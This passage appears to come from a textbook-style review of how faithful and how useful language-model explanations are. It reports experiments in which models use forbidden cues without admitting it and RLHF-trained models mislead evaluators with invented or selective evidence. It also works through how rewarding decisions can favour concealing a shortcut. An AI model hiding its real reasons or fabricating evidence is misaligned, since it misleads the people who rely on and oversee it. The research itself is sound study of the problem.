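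Let A be the share of correct predictions. The simulatability gain is A(with) − A(without). Five points of gain are worth more to a predictor that was already right 90% of the time, and so halves its mistakes, than to one that was right only 50% of the time. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

For the model Gemma 3 4B, predictors were right 70.37% of the time without its explanations and 81.19% with them. This is a gain of 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, or a normalized gain of about 0.365. The explanations therefore reduced the predictors' mistakes by more than a third. A normalized gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

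Every model's explanations helped predictors on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, based on 7,000 pairs of inputs and five predictors. Results varied widely between tasks. The normalized gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit one group of people or another. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a normalized gain of −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

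Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. Across the ten models for which they list rates, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model). GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7%. In one example from GPT-5.2, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, which the explanation gave no reason to expect.

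### How much of the gain comes from faithfulness

An explanation might improve predictions for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning, much as random highlights helped people judge hotel reviews. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family for the same answer. These substitutes gave normalized gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations.

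The models' own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own reasoning that outsiders lack. But explanations from a model that could only guess at the reasons still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The guesses may often have been right, since different models may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. An explanation that correctly guesses the reasons is still faithful under the definition used here, which concerns only what the explanation says.

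Some of the benefit may have come just from making the model's original answer seem firmer, which other text might also have done. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the model to change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected a change 38.8% of the time, and explanations cut this to 20.4%. The stronger predictors made fewer such mistakes without explanations, and explanations helped them less. The strongest gained 4.8 points and the weakest 11.9, so a normalized gain depends on the readers as well as the explanation.

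Those readers were all language models, and a person might use the same explanation differently. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) included human participants in a similar test, with some of GPT-4's explanations, to check how well language models stand in for people. They note that the gain from an explanation can be close to zero when readers already predict well, and negative when the explanation misleads them.

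### What altered inputs can establish

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object to tests that change the input and compare the model's outputs. They argue that these tests rely on three assumptions, which they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, and that none holds for language models.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that even one model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A change after an edit may therefore be due to chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating each question, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they ran both versions of the randomNum program 30 times. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much chance limited their results. Someone who knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached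 a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved only about 35% for each model, so chance accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The tests also assume that a model responds similarly to similar inputs as long as its reasoning is similar. But even removing a comma can change a language model's answer. The cue test partly protects against this because it counts only switches to the option that the cue named. With four options, though, an answer that changed at random would still switch to that option about a third of the time. Repeated runs don't help if removing the comma changes the answer every time.

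Finally, the tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Researchers who rely on these assumptions delete the words an explanation mentions and check whether the answer changes. A language model may still call a review positive after they remove every positive word, because it can use what it learned in training. Unnatural edits may also make it behave oddly, such as by refusing to answer. These problems are serious for tests that delete words but less so for Mayne and colleagues' test, which uses real patients instead of damaged text and can change two features together.

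Even with repetition and realistic inputs, the simulatability test can count a model's inconsistency as a failure of its explanation. GPT-5.2 may have followed its principle of not taking active measures in the first dilemma and then reasoned differently in the second, in which case its explanation was faithful. The test would still count this as a failure because it assumes that the reasons a model gives for one answer should carry over to similar cases. That is a fair expectation, but it requires more than an accurate account of a single answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) concludes that no single measure of explanation quality is enough for every task, and the tests described here measure different things.

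### Simulatability as a kind of usefulness

The simulatability gain has the same form as Guo and colleagues' behavioural value, with the model's answer to another input as the unknown state of the world and the reader's prediction of that answer as her action. Simulatability is therefore a kind of usefulness, but it measures how much an explanation helps the reader predict the model rather than answer the question.

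MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to young children shows how a faithful explanation can differ from a useful one. A doctor who reads the rule can predict what the program will do with any six-year-old, but she can't tell from it whether to overrule the program. If she reads instead that the drug can stain children's teeth, she can better judge the program's choice, but she won't know at what age the rule stops applying.

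Simulatability is a kind of usefulness, so it can also miss a false explanation. Someone who believed Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 would predict that it answers 72 to 47 + 25, and so would someone who knew about the rough estimate and the exact last digit. Both would probably have predicted 72 without an explanation, so neither account would improve their predictions. The accounts might lead to different predictions on sums that Claude gets wrong, since a poor estimate and a forgotten carry can produce different errors, but a test would need enough of those sums to reveal the difference.

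Being able to predict a model's output can still help a person decide. If an explanation shows a doctor that a model relies heavily on a patient's age, she can expect it to be wrong about an unusually young patient and give its diagnosis less weight. She needs her own medical knowledge to do this, because the explanation only helps her predict the model's diagnosis. If she can't assess a patient's condition herself, she could predict that diagnosis perfectly and still not know whether to accept it.

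## How rewarding usefulness can reduce faithfulness

Developers who want useful explanations can reward a model each time its explanation leads the recipient to a correct decision. The effect on faithfulness depends on the task. In some tasks, the reward may not depend on whether the explanation is faithful. In others, a faithful explanation may be too long for the recipient to use, so a useful one has to leave things out. An honest explanation may also earn less reward than a misleading one, in which case training favours concealment.

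### When the reward ignores faithfulness

A reward for correct decisions, like the one Shu and colleagues used, doesn't depend on how the model reached its own answer. Suppose two models both explain that they added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but only one did. Their readers decide equally well, so both models receive the same reward.

Rewarding a model for useful explanations may leave their faithfulness unchanged. But the reward doesn't drop if the explanations stop matching the model's reasoning, so it provides no incentive to keep them faithful.

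Reward models that imitate human judges can reduce faithfulness further. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, calls their tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones "faithfulness bias". The survey attributes this bias to the reward model having no access to what caused the answer. A false explanation that sounds sensible gets a higher score than a true one that sounds odd.

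### When a full account is too long to use

A chain of thought is far shorter than a complete account of the model's computation, but it can still be too long for readers to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had to find errors in chains of thought complained that the text was long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier step. They wanted a shorter version that highlighted the assumptions and turning points.

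A shorter version would be easier to use, but it would probably omit many of the false starts that some participants looked for. These participants took repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. Others focused on the initial plan or the main assumptions, so no single summary would have suited everyone.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found a similar conflict between what helps models and what helps people. The researchers trained four language models on different kinds of reasoning text. Models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 were the most accurate, but people rated that text the least interpretable and the most tiring to read. The researchers recommend producing explanations for users separately from the reasoning text. Such explanations could differ from the reasoning, as Wick and Thompson's reconstructed ones did.

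Readers' limited attention restricts how complete an explanation can be, but a short explanation can still be true. "I relied mainly on the patient's age" is short, and it may be true. However, rewarding correct decisions favours including the details that most help the reader decide, which may not be the ones that most influenced the model.

### When an honest account costs reward

A hypothetical example shows how rewarding correct decisions can favour concealment. An AI reads 100 chest X-rays and gets 90 right. In 30 of them it relies on a tag that the scanner prints on the image, and it gets 27 of those right. The tag is informative because the hospital uses one of its scanners mostly for very sick patients. In the other 70 the AI relies on how the lungs look, and it gets 63 right.

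The reader follows the AI unless its explanation mentions the tag. If it does, she decides alone, with 70% accuracy. Honest explanations mention the tag in all 30 cases where it mattered. Medical-sounding explanations never mention it and describe shadows in the lungs instead. At a second hospital the tag has nothing to do with illness, so the AI gets only 15 of the 30 right. The table shows how many decisions the reader gets right.

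| X-rays | Honest explanations | Medical-sounding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 70 where the AI relies on the lungs | 63 | 63 |
| 30 where it relies on the tag, first hospital | 21 | 27 |
| **All 100, first hospital** | **84** | **90** |
| 30 where it relies on the tag, second hospital | 21 | 15 |
| **All 100, second hospital** | **84** | **78** |

If the developer collects decisions only at the first hospital, medical-sounding explanations receive higher reward than explanations that mention the tag, so training will make the medical-sounding ones more common. This happens even though the developer never asked the model to hide the tag. The damage appears only when the second hospital starts using the system, and by then the reader can no longer tell from the explanations when to ignore the system.

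Let t be the AI's accuracy when it relies on the tag and h the reader's accuracy when she decides alone. Concealment changes the number of correct decisions by

30(t − h)

The advantage of concealment per 100 X-rays is +6 at the first hospital and −6 at the second. Concealment therefore earns more reward whenever the tag is a better guide than the reader's own judgment. If a share x of the training cases comes from the second hospital, the average advantage is 6(1 − x) − 6x, or 6 − 12x, so concealment still earns more unless at least half of the cases come from there.

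The medical-sounding explanations aren't useful at either hospital. Without any explanation, the reader would follow the AI and make 90 correct decisions at the first hospital and 78 at the second, the same as she makes with these explanations. She does better with them than with the honest explanations at the first hospital only because the honest ones make her do worse than she would with no explanation.

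That loss comes from how she reacts to the truth. If Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker knew how reliable the tag was at each hospital, she would follow the AI at the first and score 90, and decide for herself at the second and score 84. An honest explanation that included the tag's track record might therefore cause no loss. But someone would have to know that record, and a doctor would have to accept a diagnosis that she knew had no medical basis.

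### How realistic the example is

Some evidence supports the assumption that readers mostly follow the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations increased blind trust in an AI rather than appropriate reliance. The written explanations in the melanoma experiment had much the same effect on people without medical training.

Real datasets also contain cues like the scanner tag. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition models on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above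 every National Institutes of Health image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined. It scored much lower on each source separately, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the National Institutes of Health, and it scored 0.815 on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. Much of the combined score therefore probably came from telling the two sources apart. Another model could identify the source of more than 99.9% of their images, and the features that influenced it included the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

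Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. Models trained with pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other did better on new images from those two sources than models trained on balanced data, but no better on images from Indiana. The researchers caution that they couldn't identify everything that distinguished the hospitals.

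DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that models for detecting COVID-19 also relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. They warn that testing a model on outside data isn't enough to show that it relies on medical evidence. In the example, a second hospital might use its scanners the same way as the first, so concealment would still have an advantage there.

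None of these models wrote explanations, so their results make the shortcut believable but don't show that rewarding a model's explanations would teach it to leave the shortcut out.

### Math Book and BiasQA

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether reward models encourage this kind of omission. They built two tasks in which the input contains a helpful cue and an instruction not to use it, and worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

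In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. Its input includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one it has to solve. The model is told not to use the solutions. To check whether it obeys, Ferreira and colleagues replace the relevant solution with one to an unrelated problem and ask again.

One problem asks how long a patient takes to finish five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. Without the book's solution, the model multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes, which is wrong because the patient takes the first tablet at the start. With the solution, it began with the same multiplication but then listed the time of each tablet, as the book does, and correctly answered 60. It didn't mention the book. A reader could check the list and rightly accept the answer but would get a false impression of how well the model solves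 such problems on its own.

In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone whose profession is named. The model is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about professions and gender. The counterfactual input replaces the profession with a neutral word such as "person". In one example, a dental assistant tells a patient that "she" or "he" will start the procedure soon. The model wrote that it would make no assumptions about the assistant's gender, then chose "she" on the grounds that many cultures associate explaining things with women. When the sentence said "person" instead, the model chose "he" as the traditional default.

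Ferreira and colleagues measured how often the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer with and without the cue, and how often its chain of thought acknowledged the cue. They used another language model to label whether the cue was acknowledged. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 95% of a sample from Math Book but only 79% of a sample from BiasQA, where it tended to label stereotyped reasoning as present when it wasn't.

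The model used the forbidden cues before anyone applied a reward. When it wrote its most likely response to each maths problem, it was right 74.8% of the time with the solution and 56.7% without it, yet it acknowledged the solution in only 1.6% of responses. Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a cue can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. That argument is weaker here, because a reader who knows the model was told not to use the cue will assume it obeyed if the explanation doesn't mention the cue.

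### Why admitting to the cue costs reward

Ferreira and colleagues had a larger language model write three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems, then compared the scores the reward model gave them. One response was wrong and didn't mention the solutions, one was correct and mentioned using them, and one was correct and didn't mention them.

Correct responses scored higher than wrong ones whether or not they admitted using the book. Among correct responses, those that admitted it scored lower than those that didn't. When the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt, the penalty disappeared, and correct responses scored highly either way. The reward model was therefore penalising a visible breach of the instruction, which is what a developer would want. But it could detect a breach only if the response mentioned one, so the model could score highest by using the book without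 admitting it.

### What the reward did to the explanations

The simplest way to apply a reward model is to have the language model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model, so it isolates the effect of the reward model's scoring. With 16 responses to choose from, accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

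The fall in acknowledgment is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it could be due to chance. Most of the rise in accuracy didn't come from the forbidden solution, since selection raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6% even when the input didn't contain it. Including the solution raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points without selection and by 15.0 with it. The Math Book result shows that the reward model picked correct answers without picking honest explanations, but it doesn't show that the model writing the answers came to depend more on the book.

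The BiasQA result is clearer. Selection raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4% when the sentence named a profession, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it didn't. The effect of the profession therefore grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. Acknowledgments also rose, from 23.3% to 30.3%, but by less than the model's reliance on the cue.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model, using a method called direct preference optimisation. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and training made the model more likely to write responses like the best and less likely to write ones like the worst. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

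- it didn't acknowledge the cue
- the answer was correct (in Math Book) or stereotypical (in BiasQA)
- the model gave a different answer without the cue

In BiasQA, unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% after training with the larger of two reward models. The trained model again chose "she" for the dental assistant, this time explaining that formal English increasingly uses "she" as a default. With the smaller reward model, the rate barely changed, falling to 13.2%. In Math Book, the rate rose from 24.8% to 27.2% with the larger reward model and to 25.7% with the smaller.

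The increases were often bigger when the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts instead of a single response. By that measure, the rate in BiasQA rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model but fell to 9.8% with the smaller one. In Math Book, it rose from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. For Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller language model, the Math Book rate rose from 21.1% to 39.9% by the same measure.

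Some explanations in these counts may reflect only chance changes of answer, but chance affects the rates before and after training alike, so it probably doesn't explain the increases. Training does reduce faithfulness, but how much depends on which reward model is used for scoring.

### Telling the reward model what the cue did

Ferreira and colleagues' fix is to give the reward model the information it lacks. During training, they run each prompt a second time without the cue. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the end of the original response before the reward model scores it. In Math Book, this sentence says that the model used the solutions. The reward model can then penalise a breach that the original response doesn't mention.

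They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The simple rule adds it whenever the answers with and without the cue differ. The stricter rule adds it only when the answer with the cue is correct or stereotypical and the answer without it isn't. The stricter rule is triggered less often by chance differences, but the developer has to know which answer the cue favours.

When the reward model chose among 16 responses, the stricter rule removed 41% of the cue's effect on accuracy in Math Book and 71% of its effect on stereotyping in BiasQA. The simple rule removed 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from selecting which responses to add it to.

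The results after training were less even. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful when the model wrote one response to each prompt.

| Training | Math Book, larger reward model | Math Book, smaller reward model | BiasQA, larger reward model | BiasQA, smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward | 27.2 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
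| Repair, simple rule | 28.3 | 24.5 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Repair, stricter rule | 23.6 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 7.4 |

In BiasQA, both rules brought the rate below its starting level. In Math Book, the stricter rule helped a little, and the simple rule made almost no difference. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, the Math Book rates stayed above 31% with either rule, compared with 27.2% before training.

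A likely reason is that the model loses more reward by giving up the cue in Math Book than in BiasQA. The reward model scores correct answers above wrong ones, even in responses that disclose use of the book, so a model that can't solve a problem still earns more reward by copying the solution. In BiasQA neither pronoun is wrong, so the model loses no reward by ignoring the profession.

The repair also works mainly by discouraging the model from using the cue, not by encouraging it to acknowledge the cue. Ferreira and colleagues add the sentence whether or not the explanation already acknowledges the cue, so a response earns no extra reward for doing so. When the reward model chose among 16 responses under the stricter rule, reliance on the cue fell sharply, but acknowledgments hardly changed (from 1.7% to 1.8% in Math Book and from 30.3% to 29.0% in BiasQA). If a developer wanted the model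 to keep using a cue and report it, they would need to reward the reporting as well.

The method also requires the developer to know about the cue and be able to remove it. This is easy when the cue is a block of solutions the researchers inserted themselves. In the X-ray example, the developer would first have to suspect the tag. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models could look for cues from a prepared list and rewrite the input without them, but they haven't tested this. They did test their Math Book models on 300 questions about software, and the stricter rule reduced the solution's effect in three of four comparisons, by about two points each time.

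### Approval and correct decisions

The reward models in these experiments imitate people's preferences between responses, so they reward responses that people would approve of. A person grading the responses herself would do the same, since she would see only the text. More careful graders might penalise admitted breaches more consistently, which would make it even more advantageous to leave breaches unmentioned.

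Training a model to win approval can also make its explanations less useful. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments. Evaluators then read the model's choice and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6.0 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 65.1% of its answers, up from 41.0%.

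The trained model had learned to invent evidence, or to select only the evidence that supported its answer. A reward for correct decisions would have penalised this whenever it led an evaluator to a wrong answer, so it would be a better guide to usefulness than approval. But it would still have given full reward to invented evidence that helped an evaluator reach the right answer.

The Math Book results don't show whether rewarding correct decisions also teaches models to conceal cues. In Math Book, admitting to the cue lowers the reward because it reveals that the model broke the instruction. If the reward depended on whether a reader correctly accepted or rejected the answer, the admission might help, since "The book gives 60 minutes" is a good reason to accept 60. With the scanner tag, the same reward encourages concealment, because the reader distrusts a cue that happens to be reliable.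 The effect of the reward depends on whether readers trust a cue as much as they should.

Shu and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, so their experiment doesn't settle the question either. To test it directly, researchers could give a model a cue that is reliable during training, have the model recommend an answer and explain it, and reward the model when readers decide correctly. They could then compare how often its explanations mention the cue before and after training, and check how well readers decide once the cue stops working.

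Such a test would need care with the simulator that stands in for readers. If few explanations in its training data admitted to using a cue, the simulator would have little basis for predicting how readers respond to such an admission. It might then penalise honest explanations that real readers would have handled well, or fail to penalise ones they would have handled badly.

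## When a useful but unfaithful explanation is good enough

In Math Book, the model's explanation hid that it had copied the answer of 60 minutes, but the list of tablet times still let a reader confirm that 60 was right. A reader making a single decision may need only that confirmation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people who decide with an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and it treats faithfulness as largely irrelevant to such decisions.

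Their case for accepting an unfaithful explanation rests on three premises:

- The recipient wants only to get this decision right.
- The explanation lets her verify the answer.
- Once she has verified the answer, knowing how the model found it adds nothing to her decision.

The claim that the model's route adds nothing follows from the definitions that Guo and colleagues use. If some information V tells the recipient the true state of the world s, she can take the best action for s every time. Her expected score is then

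R(V) = E[ max over a of u(a, s) ]

Nobody can score higher than this, so adding F, a faithful account of the model's reasoning, leaves her score unchanged: R(V, F) = R(V). This holds only if V settles the matter. If she is still unsure after checking, F might help.

Fok and Weld also limit the argument to one isolated decision. They accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI is good at, and may help developers debug or audit it.

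### Answers that a reader can check

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that a route leads from the entrance to the exit and highlights a path. The reader follows the path and checks that it never crosses a wall. It makes no difference to her whether the AI searched forwards, searched backwards or guessed.

A reader who can check answers like this can do better than either she or the AI would do alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the reader's accuracy without help. If she accepts every right answer and solves the problem herself whenever the AI is wrong, then

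team accuracy = a + (1 − a)h

In their example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a reader's accuracy from 80% to 82%. The formula assumes she is equally accurate on the problems the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

Graph colouring works the same way. The task is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 20 points has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible colourings. A finished colouring doesn't show how it was found, but if the network has 40 links, checking it takes only 40 comparisons.

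For a factual question, the explanation can be a passage from a source the reader trusts. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows her the sentence in an encyclopedia, she can accept the answer by relying on the encyclopedia instead of the AI, even if the model drew the answer from its training and looked up the passage afterwards. She needs to see the real passage, since a model can invent a quotation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared retrieved passages with explanations by a language model. Both helped people assess answers faster without reducing their accuracy, but they differed in how much they led people to rely on the AI.

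A mathematical proof can also differ from the reasoning that led to the result. Suppose a model notices that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 equal 1, 4 and 9, and guesses that the first n odd numbers add up to n². It then writes a proof. The rule holds for n = 1, and if it holds for n, adding the next odd number gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it holds for every n. The model didn't find the rule this way, but a reader who follows the proof knows that the rule is true. Fok and Weld point out that people also solve problems by quick intuition and justify their answers afterwards.

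A useful but unfaithful explanation is not enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether her own proof is right. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish a check that establishes an author's statement from one that also follows the author's argument. They use the verdict "PROOF-CHANGED" when a claim holds by some other argument. The mathematician would learn from that verdict that her theorem is true, but not whether her proof works.

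Eigner and colleagues also warn that a check can succeed on the wrong statement. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. In one case they take from Bastounis and colleagues, the formal version of an estimate used m + 5 derivatives instead of m + 4. Verification therefore includes checking that the explanation supports the answer the reader needs. This is a growing problem in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written manuscripts, and only about 42% of the main results had been translated into Lean.

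The reader must also know enough to carry out the check. Fok and Weld compare this with group psychology research by Laughlin and Ellis, who found that a group could solve a mathematical problem if one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it, provided the others knew enough to recognise a correct solution. Someone who can't do algebra can't verify the proof about odd numbers, so the same explanation can be good enough for one reader and not for another.

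### What checking costs

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 340 people to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

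The paths made people more accurate and less likely to accept wrong suggestions only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. They made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the effort of solving the maze themselves and the ease of just accepting the suggestion. A path through a small maze saves little work because the maze is already easy. Consistent with this account, people in their later experiments accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check or when a correct answer earned them more money.

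The experiment also supports the claim that faithfulness isn't needed. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated the AI and generated the paths themselves, so the paths didn't represent any model's reasoning, but they still helped. However, the design made checking easier because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake.

### What a broken path leaves open

A path that crosses no wall proves that a route exists, but if the path runs through a wall, another may still succeed. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability.

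Suppose 60 of 100 mazes have a route. The AI draws a valid path in 48 of them and a broken path in the other 52. A reader who sees a valid path can be certain that a route exists. If she concludes that there is no route whenever the path is broken, she will be wrong in 12 of those 52 mazes, or 23%. To avoid these mistakes, she has to search all 52 herself. Colouring has the same limit, because one failed colouring doesn't show that every other colouring would fail.

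A small change to the question can remove even the one-sided check. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that must identify the nearest of three exits from a maze. A path to the recommended exit shows that the exit is reachable, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would solve this. That is true if the maze has no loops, because only one direct path leads to each exit. If the maze has loops, the AI could draw an unnecessarily long path to the nearest exit, and the reader couldn't tell without searching for a shorter one.

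A partial check can still be useful. Fok and Weld expect that a path covering 90% of the route would save the reader enough effort to improve her decisions. They see verification as a matter of degree, which depends on the task, the explanation and the person.

### When the reader cannot check the answer

For most tasks that researchers have studied, explanations offer much less than a partial path to verifying the answer. Many highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the AI. Fok and Weld argue that such an explanation can occasionally expose a bad reason but rarely confirms an answer, and they describe two ways it fails the reader even if it is faithful.

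The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason. In one example, a film review praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The praise is real and may be what led the AI to its answer, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will probably agree. She could catch the mistake by reading the whole review, but then she wouldn't need the highlights.

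The AI may also be right for the wrong reason. If it diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt it and may reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't, she has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time. The scanner tag in the earlier X-ray example caused the same problem at the first hospital, where faithful explanations led the reader to set aside advice that was usually right.

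The second hospital in that example shows that a faithful explanation can help even when the reader can't use it to verify a diagnosis. The explanations there help her recognize when to distrust the AI, so the two do better together than either would alone. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations sometimes reveal flaws serious enough to produce such complementary performance, but they think this is rare. How rare it is matters a great deal to their theory, because in these cases the benefit comes from faithfulness.

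No explanation lets a judge verify a forecast of whether a prisoner will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Even if an explanation faithfully showed that the AI relied on age and previous arrests, she still couldn't know whether this prisoner would reoffend. She can only estimate whether the AI's forecast or her own is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld therefore propose assessing people's reliance by whether they follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would, rather than by how each case turns out. To form that expectation, a judge needs evidence about the AI, such as its record on similar cases. An unfaithful explanation would give her false evidence about how it works.

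### The 29 results

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from published experiments. For each, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance.

| Did the explanation enable verification? | Complementary performance | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
| No | No | 21 |

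The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with the AI. The 21 failures include predictions of income, reoffending and apartment prices, mostly with explanations that ranked or highlighted the features behind the AI's answer.

In the three unclear cases, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence also did better than either people or the AI alone. One of these cases used LSAT questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed that experiment and notes that explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with no visible improvement overall.

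The match between verification and success is perfect, which would be strong evidence if independent judges had classified the explanations without knowing the results. But Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, after the experiments had been published, and some of their choices look debatable. For example, they record no verification in an experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which people read arguments about questions on long documents, but they record it in one by Bowman and colleagues with similar questions. The main difference in the table is that Bowman's participants could interact with the AI. Interaction may well make answers easier to verify, but someone else could have classified both experiments the same way.

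The table also doesn't record whether the explanations were faithful. It supports the claim that verification helps, but it can't show that unfaithful explanations help as much as faithful ones.

### Later experiments

If the theory is right, explanations should help little when readers can't check the answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, created this situation by giving high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right. Half of the answers were correct.

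The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
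| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

A maze without a route has no valid path, so a valid path perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. People given arguments for an answer accepted 75% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones, so the arguments did little to separate the two. This fits the theory, but each group had only 25 people, and the differences in correct judgements could be due to chance.

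Easy checking doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw an explanation. The gap is about four judgements in 152, so the explanations probably made no difference. Like the people with small mazes, these students already did well on their own.

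Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether explanations let readers verify answers, which could replace judgements like those in Fok and Weld's table. They divide answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the explanation. They then calculate the reader's accuracy with the explanation in each group and average the four results, giving each equal weight. Random judgements score 0.5, and so does accepting every answer, however accurate the AI is.

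They applied this measure on a large scale by using language models as readers, and found that more accurate models tended to write explanations that scored lower. Preference training also made some mistakes harder to catch. Readers accepted some wrong answers to school arithmetic problems when they saw no explanation. With explanations from one small model, they caught 71.7% of these mistakes before the model's preference training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong explanations more fluent and so removed signs of error.

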